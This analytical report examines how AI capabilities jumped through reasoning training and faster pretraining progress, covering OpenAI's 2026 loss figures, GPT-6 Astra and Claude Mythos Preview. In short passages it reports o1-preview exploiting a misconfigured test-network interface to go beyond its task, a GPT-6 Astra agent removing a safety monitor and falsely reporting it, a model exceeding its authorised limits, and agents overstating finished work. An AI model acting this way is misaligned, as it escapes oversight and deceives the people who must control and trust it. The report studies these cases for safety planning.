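### The size of the jump in effective compute

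An increase in index points is hard to compare with a planned scaling step, so Epoch AI has also tried to express the gain as an amount of compute. Its *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's ordinary GPT models. It then uses the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model, and divides that by the pretraining compute of the ordinary model the reasoning model was probably built from.

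GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Estimates of this multiplier for other benchmarks and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet range from 1x to 100x, with a central value of around 10x. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts. On GPQA Diamond, an increase of less than 1.2x in raw compute therefore probably gave about a 9x increase in effective compute, equivalent to more than one and a half fourfold scaling steps.

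Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain. The curve is based on few models and ignores ordinary improvements in pretraining methods, which probably makes the gain look too small. The matching of models is also partly guesswork, since o3 may have come from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. Epoch AI also suggests that the gain may be larger than the Transformer's on these benchmarks, but that seems doubtful at scale, since Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the Transformer had a 77x lead over the LSTM at 2017 compute levels.

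The gains were broad but uneven. Epoch AI compared pairs of reasoning and ordinary models across its collection of benchmarks and found essentially no improvement on about 10% of them, and gains of more than 5 percentage points on most of the rest. Reasoning models improved little at guessing where a photograph was taken or writing fiction, and a lot at competition mathematics. This may be because a program can check a mathematical answer and so supply the reward, though some open-ended tests improved as well. It is still hard to predict which skills a given round of reasoning training will improve. This makes safety testing harder, because a dangerous skill may improve when the developer doesn't expect it to.

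### An overhang of latent ability

Language models could reason in steps long before developers trained them intensively to do it. By 2022, researchers had found that adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to a question improved a model's answers. GPT-4 could already reason this way when OpenAI released it, eighteen months before o1-preview. The loss of OpenAI's base models hardly changed in between, but OpenAI had trained o1-preview to use long chains of thought well.

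Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's V3 base model got 15.6% of the AIME questions right, which gave the training loop correct attempts to reinforce. If every question had been equally hard for the model, it would have had about a 93% chance of solving each one at least once in 16 tries. Guo and colleagues conclude that base models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", and that realizing this potential takes hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute.

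DeepSeek traces some of that potential to the pretraining text, which contained a lot of mathematics and code. The text also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which people had posted on the web. DeepSeek says it did not include them on purpose. R1-Zero is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears of what a base model trained only on human writing could do. It is still good evidence for an overhang, because the potential was in the base model before reinforcement learning began, wherever it came from.

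R1-Zero's training may have created new abilities rather than only drawing out old ones, since accuracy rose fivefold and the model became much more likely to check its own work. The distinction makes little practical difference to a safety tester. A test of the base model would have recorded 15.6% accuracy, and about 4% more compute produced a model that scored 77.9%.

Other laboratories had similar base models and enough chips to do the same. Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and Anthropic all released reasoning models within six months of o1-preview. The whole industry shares this kind of overhang, and once one company shows that a gain is possible, its competitors can quickly achieve it too.

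Small tests could have given some warning. The prompting results were an early sign, and the gains from reinforcement learning turned out to be fairly regular. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart in which accuracy on the AIME rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute, so a developer could have extrapolated from its first small runs. It could also have stopped a run partway and tested the model, because reinforcement learning proceeds through thousands of small updates. The curve is not fully reliable, though, since in DeepSeek's run one change to the maximum answer length produced a visible jump near the end.

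### Epoch's acceleration

The effect is visible in the industry's overall rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best ECI score grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of about 90%. Growth in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024.

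The ECI break falls five months before o1-preview's release. Reasoning training can't have caused progress before it was used in a released model, but the date of the break is only an estimate. When scores jump suddenly, a fitted line with one bend will often bend a little before the jump.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the claim more carefully. It fits eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to curves that shoot up to infinity, to each of four measures of ability. It then fits each curve only to earlier models and checks how well it predicts the scores of later ones, mainly over the following six months. Progress sped up on three of the four measures, namely the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks.

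Across those three measures, two separate straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for all the others. Since 2024, reasoning models have shown both a one-time jump in performance and improvement two to three times as fast as that of other models. Several accelerating curves predicted individual measures almost as well, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the exact growth rate.

The fourth measure comes from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted this measure best, meaning no acceleration was detected. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change might have gone undetected. But it is also the measure furthest from what laboratories train for. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics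 and programming, where programs can check answers, and Epoch AI warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

The individual scores suggest that the jump came in stages. According to Epoch AI, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 128.9 on the ECI, o1-preview reached 135.2 in September and o1 reached 142.3 in December. The score for o1-preview is very uncertain, but OpenAI did have an intermediate model to study before releasing the stronger one, as staged scaling calls for, although it got that model without a large new pretraining run.

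### Toby Ord's case that the gains will run out

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning scales surprisingly badly, and that the early gains were cheap only because developers had spent so little on it before. His argument depends on the difference between training a model for longer and letting it reason for longer when someone uses it.

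He starts with two OpenAI charts for o1. In the first, 100 times more reinforcement learning raises accuracy on the AIME from about 33% to 66%. In the second, 100 times more thinking when the model is used raises it from about 20% to 80%. A tenfold increase in training therefore raises accuracy roughly half as much as a tenfold increase in thinking. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3 fits this, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000x increase.

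Ord derives a rule of thumb that 10x more reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as 3x more thinking. He checks it against o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1. On OpenAI's charts, o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to do equally well, as the rule predicts.

Reinforcement learning compares even less favourably with pretraining. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100x more pretraining compute than the last. Earlier research suggests that matching a 100x increase in training compute takes about 1,000x more thinking. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking, so matching one GPT generation would take 1,000,000x more reinforcement learning. Part of the reason is that the model learns little from each attempt. In pretraining, it gets feedback on every token, but in reinforcement learning, it may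 write 30,000 tokens and learn only that the answer was wrong.

For the first few steps, this inefficiency added little to total training compute. If o1's reinforcement learning added 1% to its training compute, as Ord assumes for illustration, a tenfold increase for o3 would have brought the total to only 1.1 times the compute used for pretraining. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 units to 11. A chart that xAI published in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 already used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord expected the other companies to get perhaps one more jump for little extra compute.

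He also argues that most of the gain in the move to reasoning models came from longer thinking. In OpenAI's data, the reasoning model does somewhat better than the base model when both write answers of the same length. Its training also lets it make good use of answers about 30 times longer, which improves its results far more. But when Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, it found that training and thinking contributed about equally, so a total gain of 10x would be roughly 3x from each. Some of the gain credited to training may come from longer answers, because even without extended thinking Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor.

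The two results conflict less than they seem to, since the training made the long answers useful. The difference still matters for safety tests, because a test that cuts a model off early will understate its ability if much of that ability appears only when it thinks for a long time. Anyone who later lets the same model think longer will then get a more capable system without new training. Longer thinking also costs money with each use, which limits how many copies can run at full strength.

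Ord's argument about compute is partly reassuring for staged scaling. While reinforcement learning used a tiny share of total compute, a developer could increase it tenfold and barely change the total. If Ord is right, that period has ended or soon will, and further increases of this kind will show up in compute figures like any other scaling step. However, a better training algorithm could still greatly reduce the compute that reinforcement learning needs. The slopes in his analysis also come mainly from one kind of mathematics test, and he read them off charts that in some versions lack numbers on the compute axis.

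Overall scores show no sign of a slowdown so far, since the best ECI score has stayed on the straight line that Epoch AI fits from September 2024. Ord could still be right, because OpenAI's pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026 and may have kept scores rising as the easy gains from reinforcement learning ran out.

### A single speed-up at each laboratory

The best score at any moment comes from whichever company is ahead, so a change at one company can look like a change across the industry. According to nostalgebraist, this happened in 2024: OpenAI sped up that year, but Anthropic did not until late 2025.

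Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check. OpenAI's score rose from 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 128.3 with GPT-4o in May 2024, about 2 points a year, and then to 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025, about 18 points a year. Anthropic's rose from 119.2 with Claude 2 in July 2023 to 130.0 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, about 11 points a year, and then to 143.1 with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, about 14 points a year. Anthropic's progress sped up only a little, far less than OpenAI's.

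The early scores are imprecise, and the estimated rates depend on which models are compared. If the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 121.9, replaces the original, OpenAI's earlier rate rises to about 7 points a year. OpenAI's acceleration is still much larger than Anthropic's. The scores are also consistent with a later speed-up at Anthropic, since Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 149.9, six points above a model from that August. But two models are too few to establish a new trend.

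If nostalgebraist is right, an industry-wide average is a poor guide for a developer planning its next step. Based on its record up to GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI would have expected to gain perhaps 1 to 4 points over the next seven months, but it had gained 14 by the release of o1 in December. Anthropic had already been improving rapidly for other reasons, so adopting the same kind of training changed its trend much less.

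### Testing at o1's release

Before releasing o1-preview, OpenAI tested it under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. At the time, the framework rated four areas of risk as low, medium, high or critical, and OpenAI could release a model only if every area was at medium or below once safeguards were in place. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o low for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it rated o1-preview medium because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The ratings for cybersecurity and acting autonomously stayed low.

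So the tests did register the jump, which raised the model's rating by one level, to the highest that still allowed release. The low autonomy rating was also somewhat reassuring, but METR, which tested the model before release, warned against treating its own results as an upper limit on the model's abilities. It had little time, and it had to adapt software written for other models to run o1-preview as an agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps). With the basic version of that software, o1-preview did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After some adjustment, it made real progress on two of seven AI research tasks.

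o1-preview behaved in a worrying way during one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests. The task was to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the test network, found a misconfigured control interface and used it to start a new copy that printed the text. It had gone beyond the intended task, though in a test where the consequences were small and the testers could examine what happened.

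DeepSeek published R1's parameters, so anyone could download the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Guo and colleagues rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and acknowledged that better reasoning could make dangerous plans more workable. If later tests uncovered a danger, DeepSeek could not recall the copies people had already made, whereas OpenAI could still restrict or withdraw o1.

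## OpenAI's base models of 2026

OpenAI's reasoning models improved quickly while the base models under them barely changed. In 2026 the base models began to improve quickly too. The evidence is the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Companies normally keep such numbers secret, but Jakub Pachocki published these on 22 November 2026 to support a proposed industry limit on pretraining loss, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

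### A sudden fall in loss

OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own codebase. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of that code, so OpenAI can score every model on the same material. A model could do well on public text by memorising it, but OpenAI's code isn't public. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI staff who joked that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code). So OpenAI's researchers were judging models by this number long before they published it. The series leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data makes their ability to predict code a poor guide to their general ability.

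The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, then stayed near 0.90 through GPT-5.2, except for the larger GPT-4.5 at 0.876. It started falling again with GPT-5.3 in February 2026. On Mowshowitz's reading of the graph, GPT-5.5, released in April, was only about level with GPT-4.5. Microsoft's MAI-2 scored 0.819 on the same test, which the company described as "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model of mid-2026. OpenAI's later models scored below 0.8, with one at about 0.76.

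In METR's two-line fit, the yearly fall increased from 0.022 to 0.156 in February 2026. At the new rate, six months bring about the same fall as three and a half years did before.

OpenAI's progress rarely matched the old average of 0.022 a year, though. The fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, more than three and a half years' progress at that pace, and then the curve went almost flat. The record looks like two steep stretches with a plateau between them.

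To compare these falls with scaling steps, we need to convert loss into effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that a Transformer's avoidable loss falls as C^−0.093, where C is compute. If the loss floor is F, the compute an unchanged method would need to go from loss L1 to loss L2 grows by this factor:

((L1 − F) / (L2 − F))^(1/0.093)

F is unknown, so the table uses three values. It assumes that GPT-5.2 was at 0.90, close to o3, and rounds GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.82.

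| Fall in loss | Models | Floor 0 | Floor 0.4 | Floor 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.876 | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | 1.3x | 1.7x | 2.5x |
| 0.876 to 0.82 | GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0x | 3.8x | 11x |
| 0.82 to 0.76 | GPT-5.6 Sol to the model at 0.76 | 2.3x | 5.2x | 31x |
| 0.90 to 0.76 | The whole fall | 6x | 34x | 860x |

These figures are very rough because the exponent comes from small models trained on web text. Even a floor of zero, which is impossible, gives a total gain of 6x, more than a fourfold step. OpenAI had intermediate models to study, as staged scaling requires. The last step could have been 2x or 31x, depending on the unknown floor.

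### Is the acceleration real?

Mowshowitz reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and he notes that OpenAI admits the amount of test text is small.

One possible cause is the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, and a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary can cut the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If, for illustration, the new tokenizer needed 10% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per new token would equal 0.904 × 0.9 = 0.814 per old token, an improvement of almost 0.1 on GPT-4 that the graph doesn't show.

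A tokenizer change in 2024 could therefore have made the plateau look flatter than it was, but it couldn't have produced a fall two years later. In the example, counting the hidden progress would raise the old pace to roughly 0.05 a year and cut the acceleration from sevenfold to about threefold.

The test text might also make recent models look better than they are. OpenAI's engineers use its models to write code, and newer base models train on public text that includes code from earlier ones. If the snapshot contains much AI-written code, new models may predict it well partly because they have learned patterns common in earlier models' code. Researchers who choose methods by their effect on one small test will also tend to pick some that help more on that test than elsewhere. How much either effect matters depends on when OpenAI took the snapshot and how much of its code AI wrote.

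Benchmark scores, an outside check on the gains in loss, hardly sped up. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is about 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates since late 2024, while the improvement in loss sped up sevenfold.

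An artefact would explain the mismatch, but so would better pretraining that only offset fading gains from post-training. The fall in loss is probably real, because it is large and OpenAI's models gained striking new abilities over the same period, but the sevenfold figure is less certain.

### Delayed research and unused chips

gw's theory of a two-year stall followed by a catch-up gets some support from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In its illustration, the tenfold saving from reasoning methods lets a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training match one with $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, so it put its effort into post-training a smaller model, and GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5.

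Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than 3x its training compute, while the industry's very largest training runs grew about 5x a year. Growth of 5x a year would have multiplied training compute by about 56x over that period, so these models were about 19x below that trend. Epoch AI warned in September 2025 that growth in training compute "could come back with a vengeance."

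But OpenAI was already using most of these chips. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published by the news site Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP, the size GPT-5 would have had on the old trend, would have needed at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more. OpenAI would have had to use around half of its chips for three months, when it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Josh You says this "would be pretty irresponsible." These estimates suggest that OpenAI held back because it had too few chips, at least in early 2025.

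Large models also need hardware that can run them after training. A comment in the forum discussion *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* points out that Nvidia's older eight-chip servers had 1.5 terabytes of fast memory, while the racks that began arriving in large numbers in 2025 have 13.7 terabytes. One of the new racks can hold a model of about 7 trillion parameters. Another 2025 comment, in *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, expected training compute to keep growing until companies completed their first one-gigawatt sites in 2026, such as OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas. If these commenters are right, OpenAI had to wait for machines that could train and serve bigger models, which would explain the timing of the 2026 fall without a hidden failure.

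Reports from 2024 suggest trouble with large training runs. According to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, The Information reported that Orion, the model OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5, improved on earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointment at Google and Anthropic. The research firm SemiAnalysis disagreed about Anthropic, saying that Claude 3.5 Opus had scaled as expected and that Anthropic kept it in-house to generate training data for a smaller model that was cheaper to run. An outsider can't easily distinguish a failed training run from a successful one whose model the company decides not to sell.

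The loss figures can be used to estimate roughly how much more compute the fall would have required without better methods. A full GPT generation usually uses 100x more compute than the last, so GPT-4.5, half a generation after GPT-4, should have used about 10x more than GPT-4. Its loss was 0.034 lower. If each further tenfold increase lowered loss by the same amount, the fall from 0.876 to 0.76 would take 3.4 more tenfold increases, or over 2,000x more compute. No company's chip stock grew that much in eighteen months, so on these figures OpenAI must also have had much better methods.

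This conclusion could be wrong if the new tokenizer needs 10% fewer tokens for the same text. GPT-4.5's loss would then be 0.788 in GPT-4's tokens, an improvement of 0.122 over GPT-4 for ten times the compute. The model at 0.76 would be at 0.684 in the same units, a further fall of only 0.104. About 7x more compute could have produced that, and OpenAI might have had that many more chips by 2026.

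There is better direct evidence for delayed research. Greg Brockman's remark about two years of research was about GPT-5.5, which he said capped a two-year effort but was "in many ways" a beginning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. At GPT-5.5's launch in April 2026, Pachocki told reporters to expect "extremely significant improvements in the medium term." GPT-5.5's loss was only about level with GPT-4.5's, so most of the fall in loss came after the model that was supposed to cap the effort. Pachocki evidently expected more, perhaps because OpenAI already had results from trials or from larger runs in progress. Outsiders had no such results until November.

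OpenAI's explanation is close to gw's. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the steep fall mostly to "long term research and compute investments" and partly to automation. The two accounts differ on whether something had gone wrong, since OpenAI describes only investments that took time to produce results. A company would naturally prefer that description, but it would also be honest if the hardware was delayed and the research took a long time. Neither account explains why Anthropic's progress sped up at around the same time, unless both companies were waiting for the same generation of machines.

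### How much did AI contribute?

Pachocki adds that AI has already made "meaningful design contributions" to OpenAI's most recent models. If AI systems had caused much of the acceleration, there would be little reason to expect it to end, because each better model would help build the next.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own. The agents' success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. They did well at monitoring training runs (79%) but poorly at launching them (35%) and writing the code that serves models to users (25%).

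The timing suggests that AI had little to do with the start of the acceleration. A company settles much of a base model's design before pretraining, which takes months, so OpenAI designed the first models of the acceleration when its agents still failed at more than three-quarters of two-to-four-hour tasks. The agents may have contributed more to later models. According to iXBT, OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited humans with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But OpenAI's pretraining researchers said they had worked out some designs with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

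The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an independent test that METR ran on a small pretraining problem, the NanoGPT speedrun. Volunteers in the speedrun compete to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, through 82 improvements. METR gave six AI models the record-holding code from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%. People had spent roughly $2,500 on each 1%, so the best agents were competitive only on small budgets. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original.

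Humans had already improved the code in this test 78 times, so easy gains were scarce. The test also provides little evidence about methods that depend on scale. Still, an AI that could account for a sevenfold acceleration at OpenAI should have found a gain of more than 1% here.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion from OpenAI's data. He finds that the length of real research tasks agents completed with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts had predicted. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, Naam's figures understate the progress.

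AI can also help by speeding up routine tasks, without contributing good ideas of its own. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers can now test some experimental tools in one day instead of several. It adds that more activity doesn't by itself establish faster scientific progress, since agents often present work as finished when it needs heavy correction. All of this evidence fits OpenAI's account, in which automation played a smaller part, better than one in which automation was the main cause.

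### The missing data

The most useful missing number is the loss per byte of text, which doesn't depend on how a tokenizer divides it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested that companies report it:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (0.693 × number of bytes)

The 0.693 converts natural logarithms into bits. OpenAI could apply this formula to every model since GPT-3.5 and settle the tokenizer question. It could also repeat the measurement on ordinary prose and on code that people wrote recently without AI. If the curve bends in February 2026 on every kind of text, the acceleration is not an artefact of OpenAI's codebase.

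OpenAI would also need to publish the pretraining compute of each model. If GPT-6 Astra used 20 times as much as GPT-5.2, the extra compute explains much of the fall. If it used twice as much, better methods explain nearly all of it. A cleaner test would be to train two mid-sized models with the same raw compute, one with 2025 methods and the other with 2026 methods.

Whether OpenAI was using up a backlog of methods or discovering them faster depends on when the important ones first worked in small trials. If those trials succeeded in 2024 and 2025, OpenAI was using up a backlog, and losses should fall more slowly once it runs out. If researchers found most of the methods in 2026, the pace could continue. OpenAI's laboratory records would show these dates and which ideas came from AI. Without the records, outsiders will have to wait for the 2027 losses, which could fall quickly either because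 the backlog was large or because AI had begun to contribute more.

### Unforeseen abilities

For more than a year, OpenAI tested its models on unsolved problems in mathematics. Pachocki says that "groundbreaking results" began with a model that had a loss of about 0.76, and that he and his colleagues watched the solutions arrive one after another in a Slack thread. He also says that transformative abilities in cybersecurity emerged below a loss of 0.8, and that nobody could have known beforehand that these abilities would appear at those losses. When the graph came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

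Gradual improvement can cause this kind of jump when a task requires many correct steps in a row. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and a single error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the proof about 8% of the time (0.95^50), and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish it about 60% of the time. If the proof were harder, or the model started at 90%, the early success rate would be close to zero. A test that counts only solved problems would then show almost no sign of the coming jump, even though accuracy on each step was improving steadily. Easier problems, or partial credit for useful steps, would probably have revealed the progress earlier.

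Mowshowitz accepts that the mathematical results followed the upgrade but doubts that the lower loss necessarily caused them. Everything about the models was improving at once, including post-training, which had made o3 far better than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. OpenAI could test whether lower loss was the cause by giving two base models with different losses the same post-training and comparing their success on the same problems.

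Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. At METR's new pace, a model with a loss of 0.76 is about five months from the middle of that range, compared with about three years at the old pace.

### The forecast of an "avalanche"

Pachocki thinks the same thing could happen in pretraining research. Deep learning researchers have sometimes missed simple ideas for years, so an AI that suddenly became good at finding them could produce an "avalanche" of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. He says AI will help with safety research too, but probably not fast enough for developers to use the full acceleration safely.

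The Chinchilla correction, a simple idea that researchers missed for two years, was equivalent to about 4x more compute for a model of Gopher's size. Four independent discoveries of that size in one year would multiply to 256x, compared with the 3x that Ho and colleagues estimated for an average year. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, describes the loop behind this worry, in which clever ideas lower the loss and models with a lower loss are better at finding clever ideas.

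A proposed pretraining method has to be tested by experiment, whereas a mathematician or a program can check a proof without training anything. Testing a method whose effect depends on scale takes large experiments, which compete with other work for chips. Pachocki concedes that deep learning relies more on experimentation than mathematics does. A thousand good ideas a week would help OpenAI only as fast as it could test them, though an AI with better judgement about which ideas to try would waste fewer chips.

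OpenAI's researchers told the company that they still choose promising directions better than its agents do. One pretraining researcher doubted that this advantage would last long, according to iXBT. The speedrun results also look unpromising, but they come from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the sudden change in mathematics came with a later model. A test on open mathematical problems six months earlier would have looked unpromising too. An avalanche in 2027 is therefore plausible, but the evidence is mostly an analogy with mathematics.

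If such a breakthrough happened, a developer's estimate of its algorithmic gain, and so of the size of its next scaling step, could be out of date by the time training began.

### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, came out during this steep fall in loss. In July, before any release, agents that OpenAI was testing caused harm outside the company. On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra would reach Critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, for cybersecurity. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026).

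For two weeks, OpenAI also paused the reinforcement learning that was preparing its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. About seven months earlier, in February, GPT-5.3-Codex had been the first model OpenAI treated as High, the level below, and that was a precaution. At METR's new pace, loss falls by about 0.09 in seven months, which would have taken four years at the old pace.

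According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the release began on 3 September with a limited group of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities.

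A staged release limits who can use a dangerous ability and lets the company watch for trouble before giving more people access, but it doesn't make the training step smaller. Astra already had its abilities when OpenAI rated it Critical, and OpenAI's staff and agents were already working with it. The July harm happened during testing, which limits on public access don't cover.

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Testing between steps clearly succeeded here at the point of release, but it didn't end the sequence. By November, OpenAI's researchers were describing their work on GPT-6.2 Astra, and Mowshowitz says the graph shows a further gap between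 that model and the next internal one.

Testing had missed some problems in the model OpenAI had already released. In October, the company disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and then given a false account of its actions, The Vanguard USA reports.

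## Claude Mythos Preview and faster progress at Anthropic

Several months before OpenAI rated Astra Critical, Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too good at hacking to sell to the public. The model belonged to a new family, larger than the Opus models that had been the company's strongest. It performed far better than Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out only in February 2026. Analysts still disagree about whether Anthropic made one large jump or began to progress permanently faster.

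### What Mythos Preview could do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses a test called The Last Ones, in which a model attacks a simulated computer network. The attack takes 32 steps and requires moving between many machines. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts, and *How good is Mythos?*, by pointestimate, confirms that it was the first model to finish the test.

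Because AISI counts steps as well as finished attacks, the partial progress of earlier models gave some warning.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the test report it published on 7 April, covers 35 challenges from Cybench, a public hacking benchmark. The model solved every challenge in all 10 trials, so Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative. The model could also find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and write working attacks on them, with little human direction.

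Mythos Preview was also better at research. One outside tester gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five insights. It found four of them, while Opus 4.6 found two. An experienced engineer would probably have needed several days to a week to find and test the same four. Mythos Preview still failed to complete the task, partly because it ran out of time and partly because it judged its own ideas badly and drew overconfident conclusions. The task was also unusually easy to check, which made it well suited to AI.

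### The limits of METR's task suite

METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the true gain could be 1.3x or several times that.

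The time-horizon scale is uneven even within its range. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose almost steadily elsewhere. A modest improvement can therefore take a model from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger one. A sudden tenfold rise in time horizon may reflect a smaller improvement than it seems to, depending on where on the scale it happens.

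METR released a new version of the test in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in their report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, that the abilities useful for AI research are also becoming more difficult to test. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress on tasks that a program can check stayed exponential. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

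Anthropic's capability index, AECI, also has too few hard tests. It draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, but most of the benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's score has wide error bars. The shortage of hard tests matters for staged scaling because a large jump in capability is the most likely to exceed what the tests can measure.

### Anthropic's explanation of the jump

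Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who said that the AI models available at the time had given them no significant help. Outside reviewers received more detail, but Anthropic has kept the advance secret. The public doesn't know whether the advance improved pretraining or post-training, or how much of the jump came from making a bigger model.

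Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its models' AECI scores and divided the second slope by the first. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models it used as the breakpoint between the lines.

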